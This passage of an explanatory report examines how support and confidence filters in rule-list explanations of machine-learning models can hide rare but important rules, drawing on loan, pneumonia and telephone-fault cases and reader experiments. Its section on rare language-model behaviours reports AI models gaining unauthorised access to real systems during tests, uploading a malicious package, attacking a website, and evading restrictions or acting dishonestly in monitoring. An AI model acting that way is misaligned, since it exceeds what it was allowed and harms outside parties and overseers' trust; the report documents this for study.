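The next rule approved people who had some debt, a low credit score and a driving licence. Most of the applicants it covered also had a reasonable income and no earlier defaults, neither of which was a condition of the rule. Of all applicants with both, 98.26% had been approved, so the manager concluded that the licence and the debt had not affected the decision. The data scientist generated more training cases to break this spurious association, and the manager checked them.

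Of the 20 rules with the highest anomaly scores, two were traced to wrong labels and 16 to spurious associations. Accuracy reached 88.6% after the labels were corrected and new cases were added.

The two usual filters would have had very different effects on these rules. The thresholds assumed in the table are a minimum support of 1%, which is six of the roughly 518 training applicants, and a minimum confidence of 80%.

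| Rule | Fault behind it | Support filter | Confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule with low confidence | Inconsistent labels | Keeps it | Removes it if its confidence is below 80% |
| Approves young, single, unemployed applicants | One wrong label | Removes it | Keeps it, since its only case matches |
| Approves applicants with debt and a driving licence | Spurious association | Removes it if it covers five people or fewer | Probably keeps it |

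RuleExplorer calculates confidence from the recorded decisions, not from the model's output. The common rule evidently predicted rejection. If the forest also rejected the applicants it covered, a surrogate's version of the rule would have had high confidence. The filter would have kept it, but the manager would have had no reason to examine it closely.

The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. The test set had 500 cases, so the two improvements amount to 13 and 12 more correct answers. At most about 173 of the test cases were real applicants. The data scientist generated the rest with a program that imitates the original data, and labelled them together with the manager. The same two people then relabelled training cases and approved synthetic ones. A model trained to agree with them should do better on a test they had largely labelled themselves, even if it has become no better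 at predicting a bank's real decisions.

There was also no control condition. The pair weren't asked to inspect 20 ordinary rules, so we don't know how many of those they would have called spurious. Adding the same number of synthetic cases without looking at any rules might also have raised accuracy, but nobody tried it. Li and colleagues leave a user study comparing RuleExplorer with other interactive tools to future work. A rule in a forest has only one vote in 200, so the driving-licence rule may never have decided an application by itself.

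The 18-year-old's implausible record is the most convincing find because anyone can see that something is wrong with it without an accuracy figure. But the mistake could just as well be in the age or work history as in the label.

Banks sometimes approve people who have defaulted before, so the manager looked for exceptions in the neighbourhood of the rules that rejected such applicants. Every rule there also predicted rejection. The data scientist explained that approval models typically reject all these applicants and leave disputed cases to staff. Finding no exceptions in a list filtered by support would not have shown that the model had none, because the filter tends to remove them.

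Li and colleagues' other case concerns a model with 81,000 rules that predicts whether a share price will rise, fall or stay stable over the next seven days. A trader noticed that when a measure called KLEN was low, all the rules predicted a stable price except one, which predicted a rise. That rule covered only bank shares, which had done well while the training data were being collected. He removed the industry feature and retrained the model. On later data, accuracy for banks rose from 48.9% to 51.2%, but overall accuracy rose only from 56.26% to 56.52%, a gain of about 26 correct predictions in 10,062 test cases. The rule would have looked ordinary on its own, but it stood out because the program displayed it next to the rules it contradicted.

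### Asthma and pneumonia

In the pneumonia case, the suspicious rule was true of the data but dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

Neural networks predicted patients' risk of dying most accurately. On one dataset, a network gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 86% of pairs containing one patient who died and one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. A less accurate rule-learning program produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

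Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner. The data recorded who died but not who would have died without intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that made asthma patients' risk look low.

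The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They knew several ways to repair this, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed repair. The networks were more accurate than the rules and might have picked up patterns that the rules had missed. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a network that might recommend sending pregnant women home if they too had received aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the project chose it because anybody could see the weight on asthma and change it.

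Caruana and colleagues don't give the share of patients with asthma, so it is hard to say whether a support threshold would have hidden the rule. Their own training set, from the same project, has 9,847 patients, so a minimum support of 1% would require 99 with asthma, and a minimum of 10%, the default in the *sbrl* package, would require 985. Asthma is common enough among adults that the rule would almost certainly have passed at 1%, but it might well have failed at 10%.

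A confidence filter would not have removed the rule "asthma, therefore survives". Of the 14,199 patients in the full dataset, 89.1% survived, so if patients with asthma did better than that, the rule's confidence is above 89%. But a score that rewards short lists could easily have dropped it, like the postcode rule in the loan example, because the default rule would most likely predict survival too.

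Twenty years later, the fear of unseen patterns proved reasonable. Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that adds up separate risk scores for 46 features and ten pairs of features, and graphed each score. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. They suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but they hadn't confirmed it. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* mentions such patterns for chest pain and heart disease, and explains that nobody noticed them in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. Its author believes the old neural network had learned them, but this is a guess.

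The old rule set exposed one problem but not the others. The abstract doesn't explain why the learner missed them, and a threshold may have played no part. For someone relying on the rules, the effect was the same as if a filter had removed the rules that would have exposed those problems.

The graphs revealed a different fault in the heart-rate data. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital began entering the true rate for healthy hearts, the model would have to make predictions in a range missing from its training data. Any rule about that range would have zero support, so even a complete rule list fitted to those records would not cover it.

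Caruana and colleagues also reported a result that rested on little data. Their graph for age shows the risk falling after 100. Very few patients were over 95, and readers can see from the wide error bars that the fall is probably not real. For a model with too many terms to read, they suggest sorting the terms by several measures of importance. One is the largest effect a term can have on any single patient, regardless of how many patients it affects.

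### Faults on telephone lines

In *Small Disjuncts in Action*, Danyluk and Provost (1993) used machine learning to diagnose faults in the local loop, the part of the telephone network that connects customers to the exchange. The difficulty was the large number of small rules, meaning rules that each cover few training examples. *Evaluating Six Candidate Solutions for the Small-Disjunct Problem* (Carvalho and Freitas, 2005) reports that together these rules covered roughly half of the training examples. According to the research summary *Small Disjuncts*, they were wrong relatively often but were needed to reach high accuracy.

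This is a real example of what the hypothetical list of 80 rules, each covering half a percent of cases, was meant to show. A threshold high enough to remove all the small rules would have left about half of the known faults to be handled by rules that were not made for them.

Danyluk and Provost's program failed to learn the diagnoses when the data were noisy. They found it difficult to tell errors from genuine exceptions, partly because the errors often followed a pattern. For example, if a testing device always misread one type of cable, the records would support a small, consistent and false rule about that cable. Such a rule could have the same support and confidence as a true one. Only somebody who knew the network or checked the cable could tell them apart.

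Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, added random errors to clean data. They trained decision trees on 200 chess positions and tested them on the remaining 2,996. When 10% of the labels were wrong, small rules (those that correctly classified at most 100 test positions) covered three times as many positions as before. Many small rules in noisy data therefore come from the noise.

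Weiss and Hirsh also tested something very close to a support threshold by stopping the program from creating any branch with fewer than 20 training cases (10% of the training set). This lowered the error rate when the data contained wrong labels, but not when the labels were clean. A surrogate's labels are normally clean too, so the threshold would lose its main benefit for a surrogate. However, Weiss and Hirsh added random errors, not the systematic ones that had caused problems for Danyluk and Provost.

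Accuracy may also be the wrong way to judge the value of a small diagnostic rule. *Problem Definition, Data Cleaning, and Evaluation*, a case study of automatically dispatching technicians to faults in the local loop, warns that accuracy is misleading without an analysis of costs. An accurate rule may save nothing, while one that is often wrong may still pay for itself if it prevents enough wasted visits.

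### Rare behaviour in language models

The work on language models described here didn't involve extracting a rule list, so it doesn't test support or confidence filters. It does show how rare a behaviour can be and still concern the people responsible for a model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while the public sends billions a day, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur many times in use.

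Their method gets more out of each test query by estimating the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, even if the model's actual answer was harmless. Many queries have a small probability that isn't zero. The danger is concentrated in the few queries with the highest probabilities, and these grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If p(n) is the level that one query in n reaches, then approximately

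−log p(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10^−8 and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−6. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The riskiest of the 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 2,400 attempts, although a developer who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have seen it.

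Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. For efficiency, most experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is a proxy for a useful answer. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble those the public will send.

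A forecast of this kind estimates the size of the risk but doesn't describe the queries that cause it. A rule could describe them, if a learner found one and no threshold removed it. A condition that holds for one query in 100,000 has a support of 0.001%, while RuleMatrix's default minimum is 1%.

Reports from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contain even smaller numbers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records by then. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). In one,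 Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

The overall rate of four cases in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, is a poor guide to the risk because all four came from tests built by the same partner. In those tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards and had been told that they were in a simulation, and the rate there must have been far higher. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. But the false belief about a simulation doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real.

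The unofficial model-card summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior* lists rates from ordinary monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. Clearly dishonest behaviour and unauthorised data transfers each appeared in fewer than 0.0002%, but at a billion outputs, a rate of 0.0002% would still mean 2,000 incidents of each kind.

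## Experiments on what readers notice

A rare rule can expose a fault only if somebody sees it and takes it seriously. In the credit-card case, the program showed the odd rules to a manager who knew the business. Readers of a shortened list must first realise that rules are missing. Most experiments with readers test whether people can use the rules on the screen, which is an easier task.

### Reading the rules on the screen

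Ming and colleagues tested RuleMatrix on nine people aged 22 to 30. Six were graduate students in computer science, and none had experience extracting rules from a model. After a 15-minute tutorial and five minutes of practice, they used a list of 20 rules, with one to three conditions each, to answer 12 questions about a neural network that predicts diabetes. The questions covered six tasks, with two questions per task, and the last task had two parts. Participants took just under 15 minutes on average to answer them.

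| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Choose the text that best describes a given rule | 16 of 18 |
| Say which of several rules is in the list | 18 of 18 |
| Choose the most reliable of the highlighted rules | 17 of 18 |
| Choose the highlighted rule with the largest support | 17 of 18 |
| Choose the highlighted rule under which the model is most likely to be wrong | 17 of 18 |
| Predict the model's output for a given case | 18 of 18 |
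| Name the rule used for that prediction | 17 of 18 |

The participants got 120 of 126 answers right. Both errors in the first task came from confusing "greater than" with "less than".

None of these tasks required participants to open a collapsed entry or find a rule with low support. In three of them, the experimenters had already highlighted the rules to choose from, and in one of those three, participants had to pick the rule with the largest support. A case in the last task may have fallen under a rare rule by chance, but Ming and colleagues don't print the individual questions, so we can't check. Either way, the high scores don't show whether participants ever wondered what a closed entry contained.

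This matters because a collapsed rule still applies, but a reader who never opens the entry will go on to the default rule. In the invented loan list, that reader would wrongly expect the model to reject applicants with a blank income field, just as if the filter had deleted R7.

Ming and colleagues say they have validated readability only for lists with fewer than 60 rules and 20 features, although the display can show more than 100 rules and 30 features. The experiment used 20 rules and a dataset with eight features, so it doesn't support their estimate that filters let people explore more than 100 rules without much effort.

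Yuan and colleagues tested readers on a rare rule. Their display tool, SuRE, draws rules as a tree in which each node stands for a rule. They asked 24 students with some machine learning experience ten scored questions about a loan model, and 233 of the 240 answers were correct. One question told the students to click the node that covers the fewest applications. If the published scores follow the order of the questions, 22 of the 24 students got it right, which was the lowest score on any of the ten questions, but by only one student.

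Students can find the rarest displayed rule when told to look for it. But that rule had already passed the program's minimum support, and an analyst in a bank gets no such instruction. The students also found searching harder than reading. 87.5% strongly agreed that questions about the meaning of a given node were easy to answer, compared with 37.5% for questions that made them search.

### What analysts look for on their own

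Yuan and colleagues then watched seven bank employees use SuRE to explore the loan model. After some training, the employees had to summarize how the model behaved, and they said aloud what they were trying to find out. Sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes. The researchers sorted 53 of the employees' questions into seven groups.

| Subject of the question | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Finding rules with certain properties | 11 |
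| How a feature affects the model's output | 11 |
| Which features lead to a given output | 10 |
| Which features matter most | 6 |
| What would happen if a rule's cutoff changed | 6 |
| Generating a different set of rules | 6 |
| What leads to the model's errors | 3 |

Two employees looked for the largest node first and used it to work out how features affected the output. Another judged a feature's importance by the number and size of the nodes that used it. One looked for rules with a high error rate to learn where the model performs badly. That strategy is better suited to finding rare faults, but it covers only the displayed rules.

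The employees almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, and mostly they considered only one feature. This has much the same effect as a support threshold. If the features are unrelated and each has three bins, SuRE's default, two conditions that each select one bin describe about 11% of the cases, three describe 3.7% and four describe 1.2%. Someone who stops at two conditions will seldom think about a group much smaller than a tenth of the data, even if the list contains every rule. In DivExplorer's artificial dataset, they would find groups with a false-positive rate of 33% and miss the ones with 100%, which take three conditions to describe. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether people can't handle longer rules or just didn't in these sessions.

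Employees who knew the lending business usually started from a hunch and used the tool to check it. The others followed whatever stood out on the screen, which can't lead to a hidden rule. A hunch could, for example if a loan officer suspected that the model mishandles blank income fields, but the officer would then need a way to ask about a group for which the display has no rule. The employees often wanted to change a cutoff or write their own rule and see what the model did, but SuRE didn't let them.

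Ming and colleagues followed a hunch of this kind in their own diabetes example. Because several rules predicted that younger and lighter patients were healthy, they suspected that the network would fail on older patients without obvious signs of the disease. They checked by filtering the data instead of reading more rules. The network's accuracy was 79% on all the training patients and 62% on the 74 patients over 32 with middling blood sugar. After they removed patients with a low body mass index or a strong family history, accuracy on the remaining 62 patients was 56%. Many of these patients had diabetes that the network had missed.

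The search worked, but it was fairly easy because the group made up 11% of the training patients, and age, weight, blood sugar and family history are obvious things to check first for diabetes.

### How readers weigh support and confidence

People pay too little attention to sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants whether a large or a small hospital records more days on which over 60% of newborns are boys. The small one does, because percentages vary more when there are fewer births. Boys exceed 60% of newborns on 17% of days in a hospital with 10 births a day, and on fewer than 2% of days in one with 100. Only 22% of the participants chose the small hospital.

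Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, expect people to give too little weight to support when they compare rules. Someone choosing between a rule with 90% confidence and 1% support and one with 80% confidence and 10% support will tend to prefer the first, although its confidence is estimated from a tenth as many cases. Even psychologists trained in statistics neglect sample size, so expertise may not help much.

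In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) used 32 pairs of rules that predict whether a film has good or bad ratings. They asked paid online workers which rule in each pair was more plausible. Forty workers saw only the rules. Another 40 also saw how many films each rule covered and how many of those it classified correctly. Each group gave 160 judgments.

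In one pair of rules, the first predicted that English-language films are rated badly. It covered 995 films and was right about 518, or 52%. The second applied only to English-language films from 2010, covered 55 and was right about 29, or 53%. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second, so the second rule's slightly higher confidence is not evidence that it is more accurate.

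The table shows how strongly each figure was related to the workers' preferences, measured by Kendall's tau. Tau runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship.

| Figure | Workers who saw only the rules | Workers who also saw the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Support | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Only 0.24 is statistically different from zero. Workers who saw the figures preferred rules with higher confidence, but higher support didn't make a rule more convincing. The experiment is small, and it treats several judgments by the same person as independent, so it could have missed a slight effect of support. It also measured what people found plausible, not what they would act on.

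Kliegr and colleagues recommend presenting support as a number of cases instead of a percentage, because people handle counts better. The film workers saw counts, spelled out in full sentences, and still gave them no noticeable weight, which casts doubt on this common remedy. Kliegr and colleagues' suggestion to use the support to calculate a range for the confidence looks more promising. A rule that matched the model on seven cases out of seven would then appear with a confidence of "at least 65%" instead of 100%, so the one figure that readers do consider would reflect the sample size. Neither work tests this on readers.

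If readers overrate tiny rules, that is a reason to filter by support. Kliegr and colleagues suggest removing rules with very high confidence and very low support, since these may distort how people judge the other rules. They also recommend making exceptions to a rule easy to find, to counter overconfidence. A designer can't follow both suggestions when the exception is rare, as R7 is among applicants whom the default rule would reject. Hiding only the small rules whose lower bound is poor would be a sensible compromise. Kliegr and colleagues stress that they are applying findings from general psychology, which still need to be tested on machine learning.

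The bank employees who went straight to the largest nodes were choosing where to look first in a drawing, while the film workers were judging two rules already in front of them, with the numbers given as text. The two results need not conflict, because the same reader could easily skip most small rules and then put too much faith in the few he or she does read.

Readers can also misread a rule's wording and so misjudge how many cases it covers. In an experiment that Kliegr and colleagues describe, about a quarter of participants understood "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as covering everyone who is either. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes it cover more cases, when it covers fewer. One of the nine RuleMatrix participants also had trouble understanding that all of a rule's conditions must hold.

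Fürnkranz and colleagues found signs of the same confusion. On two of four datasets, one about quality of life in cities and one about poisonous mushrooms, workers found longer rules more plausible than shorter ones with similar coverage. When the researchers repeated the test with entry questions that checked whether workers understood "and", the share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (from 0.20 to −0.03) and weakened for mushrooms (from 0.37 to 0.28). Misunderstanding "and" can't explain the whole preference, but designers can't assume readers will recognise that a rule with four conditions rarely applies.

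### What a shorter list saves

The argument for shortening rule lists is that long ones take time to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much time in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines of rules about which meals or medicines suit various aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given one was correct, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the result of that check.

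Each additional line added about one second to the time participants took to answer correctly (1.0 seconds for meals and 1.2 for medicines). After correction for the large number of tests, the effect was statistically significant for only one of the two topics. Participants also rated longer sets as slightly harder to use, but the number of lines had no measurable effect on how often they were right.

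At that rate, deleting R6, R7 and R8 from the loan list would save a reader about three seconds per applicant but give the wrong answer for all 40 of R7's applicants. That is not worthwhile for a list of nine entries. With 300 rules, looking up a single case would take about five minutes, so the list would need to be shortened somehow. This estimate depends on each line still adding a second, which Lage and colleagues tested only up to ten lines.

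The finding about accuracy applies to careful readers of short lists. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, leaving 128 of the 300 people recruited for this part of the study. Lage and colleagues mention an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people did predict a model's output less accurately when the explanation was longer.

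Shortening a list by grouping rules can add more reading time than it saves. In another part of Lage and colleagues' study, each new concept that readers had to work out added about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines did. Readers took another 8 to 13 seconds to answer when the concept was named and defined on a separate line instead of written out wherever it was needed. Replacing six rare rules with one newly defined category may therefore save the reader no time.

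Readers don't always prefer short explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand for labour agreements, which they knew something about, and smaller ones easier for contact lenses. In an older study by Kononenko, doctors rejected a program's rules as too short.

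The most relevant of these earlier studies, by Kulesza and others, varied how much of a recommendation system's reasoning an explanation covered and, separately, how accurate it was. Lage and colleagues report its finding that completeness was important for forming a correct idea of how the system worked. But Bussone and others observed, with software that advises doctors, that more detail can also make people rely on a system too much, so a complete rule list isn't necessarily a safe choice.

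### Trust in a list without the decisive feature

Lage and colleagues showed participants the rules they needed, whereas Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when an explanation leaves out the features that matter most. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to help judges decide on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most favored earlier time in jail and missed court dates.

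The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features that the students wanted. They made the model from readable rules, so they could show it to some of the students directly. Others saw one of three explanations, each of which matched the model on at least 97% of test cases. Each student saw only one version and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

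| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Forty-one students took part in this step, about ten for each version, so the percentages are imprecise. But a gap between 9% and 70% or more is too wide to be due to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In their written reasons, the students mostly referred to whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. They judged the model by the features they were shown, so even an explanation with 97% fidelity could mislead them.

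An explanation can reach such high fidelity without the decisive features because other features carry the same information. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's simplest example, two features always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden one and the explanation uses the other, so both give the same prediction in every case.

They also prove a more general result, which one can follow by adding up disagreements:

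- Let e be the share of cases on which the best available rule set disagrees with the model.
- Let r be the share on which the model disagrees with the best substitute that doesn't use the forbidden features. The rule set then disagrees with the substitute on at most e + r of the cases.
- Let a be the fidelity lost when the rules that explain the substitute must avoid the forbidden features too. Some rule set without those features then disagrees with the substitute on at most e + r + a.
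- Going back from the substitute to the original model adds at most r again. So

disagreement with the original model ≤ e + 2r + a.

If e is 1%, r is 2% and a is 0.5%, there is a harmless-looking rule set with a fidelity of at least 94.5%. The better the permitted features predict the forbidden ones, the smaller r can be.

A support threshold can accidentally put readers in much the same position. If it deletes R6, the postcode rule, the list looks as harmless as the third and fourth versions in the table. The students' reaction to the second version suggests that seeing the postcode rule could have changed a reader's mind about the whole model.

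In a smaller follow-up, six more students from the original group could ask the explanation program questions, such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six then trusted the model. The result is encouraging for interactive tools, but the sample is very small. The students had also taken the survey that singled out race and gender, so they already knew what to ask about. A bank employee has no comparable reason to ask about blank income fields.

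### Knowing where the rules stop

A reader could avoid many of these mistakes by declining to predict the model's output when no displayed rule describes the case. *Anchors*, which builds a rule for one case at a time, suits this approach because each rule applies only when all of its conditions hold. Its forerunner, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), defines coverage as how often people think they can predict the model, and precision as how often those predictions are right. Under these definitions, people can answer "I don't know", which the multiple-choice questions about RuleMatrix didn't reward.

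In a later test of Anchors, readers given its rules predicted a model's output on new cases with higher precision than readers given other explanations or none, and with much less effort. We would expect this if people decline to predict when a rule doesn't apply, but high precision alone doesn't prove that they do.

A rule list gives readers no such cue, because the default rule supplies an answer for every case the other rules miss. After a threshold has deleted R6 to R8 from the loan list, the last entry would be less misleading if it read "no specific rule: 1,100 applicants, 81% rejected" instead of "reject". This wouldn't reveal R7, but it would show readers that the list has no specific rule for 11% of the applicants.

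None of the experiments described here hid a rare rule and measured whether readers found it. Such a test would be cheap to run. Researchers could plant a rule like R7 in a model and give one group of readers the full list, a second group a list with the rare rules collapsed, and a third group a list with those rules deleted. Each reader would write a summary of the model, as the bank employees did, and then predict its output for several applicants, including some with a blank income field. Readers could answer "I don't know" to any prediction. The second group would show how many people open a collapsed entry without being told to. If 80% of readers found the rule in the full list and only 40% found it in the collapsed one, 23 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

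## Tests of methods that keep rare rules visible

A designer who wants readers to find a rule like R7 can use alternatives to a single threshold for the whole list. Some lower the minimum support for chosen conditions or print exceptions next to the rule they contradict. Others pick out odd rules, search for rules about a single outcome, or check the logic of the rules without counting cases.

### A separate minimum support for each condition

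Liu, Hsu and Ma's *Mining Association Rules with Multiple Minimum Supports* (1999) proposed giving each item its own support threshold. Their example is a supermarket that sells few food processors and cooking pans but earns more on each. A minimum support of 0.5% is low enough to find a rule linking the two, but it also lets in many meaningless combinations of bread, cheese, milk and beer. Analysts had tried splitting the data by how often items occur, which makes it hard to find rules linking rare items with common ones. They had also merged rare items into a broader one, as the brain-tumour researchers did with their "rare tumour" category, which loses the individual items.

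With separate thresholds, a rule must reach only the lowest minimum among its items:

minimum for a rule = min(minimum of item 1, ..., minimum of item k).

Suppose the minimum support is 2% for bread, 0.2% for clothes and 0.1% for shoes. A rule linking clothes and bread with a support of 0.15% fails because it must meet the lower of the two items' minimums, which is 0.2%. A rule linking clothes and shoes with the same support passes because the lower minimum is 0.1%.

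In the loan example, the bank could set minimum support at 2% for ordinary conditions and 0.2% for postcodes and blank fields. R6 and R7 would then pass, with support of 0.9% and 0.4%. R8 would fail if its conditions are ordinary, but this would be no great loss because its evidence was doubtful. The outcome also counts as an item, so a low minimum for a rare verdict lowers the threshold for every rule that predicts it. But passing the minimum only makes a condition available to the learner. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, CORELS would still leave R6 and R7 out of its best list.

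The shortcut that makes Apriori fast also fails when items have separate minimums. Suppose items A and B have minimums of 10% and 20% and occur together in 9% of baskets. Apriori would discard the pair and every combination that contains it, but A, B and C together may still qualify if C has a minimum of 5%. Liu and colleagues solve this by sorting the items by their minimums and building each combination from the item with the lowest one. The program then reaches the triple through the pairs A with C and B with C, which only have to meet C's 5% minimum.

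Nobody wants to set a thousand minimums by hand, so they also give a formula:

minimum for an item = the larger of β × the item's frequency and a fixed floor.

With β = 0.3 and a floor of 2%, an item found in 3% of baskets gets a minimum of 2%, and one found in 10% gets 3%. They tested the formula on 100,000 artificial baskets with 1,000 items, using floors of 0.1% to 0.3% and values of β from 1 down to 1/20. Unless β was very small, the program found considerably fewer combinations than with a single threshold at the floor. The test shows that the method keeps the output manageable, but it is weak evidence of how well the method handles rare items, because the items in these data didn't differ much in frequency.

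The formula also doesn't lower the minimum support for rare combinations of common values. In DivExplorer's artificial dataset, each feature value has a support of 50%, but each faulty combination of three values has only 12.5%. With β = 0.5, each value gets a minimum support of 25%, so the program misses the faulty combinations. It finds them only if β is 0.25 or less.

### General rules with their exceptions

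Another option is to leave the rules alone and arrange them differently. Liu, Hu and Hsu (2000), in *Multi-level organization and summarization of the discovered rules*, organise rules on several levels instead of in one flat list. One such arrangement puts a general rule at the top and its exceptions directly underneath, so that readers see together what a flat list scatters over many entries. The end of the loan list could then look like this:

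- Reject all remaining applicants (1,100 applicants, 81% rejected), except:
  - if the income field is blank, approve (40 of 40 approved)
  - if R8's condition holds, approve (19 of 20 approved)

This is one line shorter than the original four entries, and fidelity stays at 91.62%. It also follows Kliegr and colleagues' advice to make exceptions easy to find, because R7 is now next to the rule that would otherwise mislead the reader about blank income fields.

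R6 is missing, though, because it rejects applicants whom the general rule would reject anyway, so it isn't an exception. To keep it, the designer would also have to list groups that the model treats more uniformly than the rest, such as a postcode where the model rejects 100% of applicants instead of 81%.

The format saves less space when a general rule has hundreds of exceptions. The designer then again has to choose among them, preferably by requiring a minimum number of cases rather than a minimum share.

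### Choosing rules because they are odd

RuleExplorer, which led the bank manager to the 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, ranks rules by how surprising they are. The method by Li and colleagues has four steps:

1. The program turns each rule into numbers. For a numerical feature, these are the lower and upper limits of the condition, rescaled so that the cases spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a categorical feature, they are the shares of cases in the categories that the rule allows.
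2. It fits a logistic regression that predicts a rule's label from these numbers. If p is the probability that the regression gives to the rule's actual label, the rule's anomaly score is 1 − p.
3. It selects up to 80 rules that together imitate the model closely and include many with high anomaly scores.
4. It assigns every hidden rule to the most similar displayed rule. When the user zooms in on a rule, the program repeats the selection among that rule's neighbours.

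Suppose nearly all rules that mention an earlier default predict rejection, so the regression gives rejection a probability of 0.95 for such rules. A rule that predicts rejection then has an anomaly score of 0.05, while one that predicts approval has a score of 0.95.

The calculation does not use support, so a rule can be either rare or anomalous without being both. R6 would probably get a low score, because it rejects applicants in a region where most rules reject. R7's score would depend on the other rules. If none of them mentions blank income fields, the regression can learn from R7 itself that such applicants are approved, and R7 will then look normal.

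The selection in the third step minimises

imitation loss − λ × (sum of the chosen rules' anomaly scores).

The loss for a case is zero if the chosen rules favour the model's label over every other label by a set margin. Otherwise, it is the amount by which they fall short of that margin. The program first sets λ to zero and looks for the margin that gives the highest fidelity. It then adjusts λ to bring in more anomalous rules without lowering fidelity by more than 1%. An exact solution would take too long with thousands of rules, so the program solves an easier version that allows fractions of rules and then rounds the result. The limit of 80 comes from the screen size and the experts' wish to see as many rules as possible.

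Users can reach every rule by zooming. On average, each of the 80 displayed rules stands for about 88 hidden ones in the credit-card model and about 1,000 in the share-price model. Two zooms will usually be enough to reach a rule, but the user has to start from the right one of the 80 displayed rules.

Li and colleagues compared RuleExplorer with RuleMatrix, Yuan and colleagues' Hierarchical Surrogate Rules, and node harvest, an older method that selects representative rules from a forest. They trained a random forest and a set of boosted trees (trees built one after another to correct earlier errors) on each of six datasets. Every method had to produce 80 rules. The table shows three of the twelve models, with fidelity measured on test cases. Node harvest can't handle more than two classes.

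| Model | Measure | RuleExplorer | RuleMatrix | Hierarchical Surrogate Rules | Node harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card, random forest | Fidelity | 95.4% | 95.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| | Average anomaly score | 0.131 | 0.088 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Wine quality, random forest | Fidelity | 87.3% | 86.7% | 74.8% | 51.8% |
| | Average anomaly score | 0.143 | 0.069 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Obesity, boosted trees | Fidelity | 94.7% | 83.9% | 72.3% | – |
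| | Average anomaly score | 0.231 | 0.000 | 0.008 | – |

RuleExplorer had the highest fidelity for eleven of the twelve models and tied with RuleMatrix on the other. Its lead over RuleMatrix averaged 3 percentage points but was less than one point for four models. A list can therefore include anomalous rules and still match the model's predictions at least as well as these other methods do.

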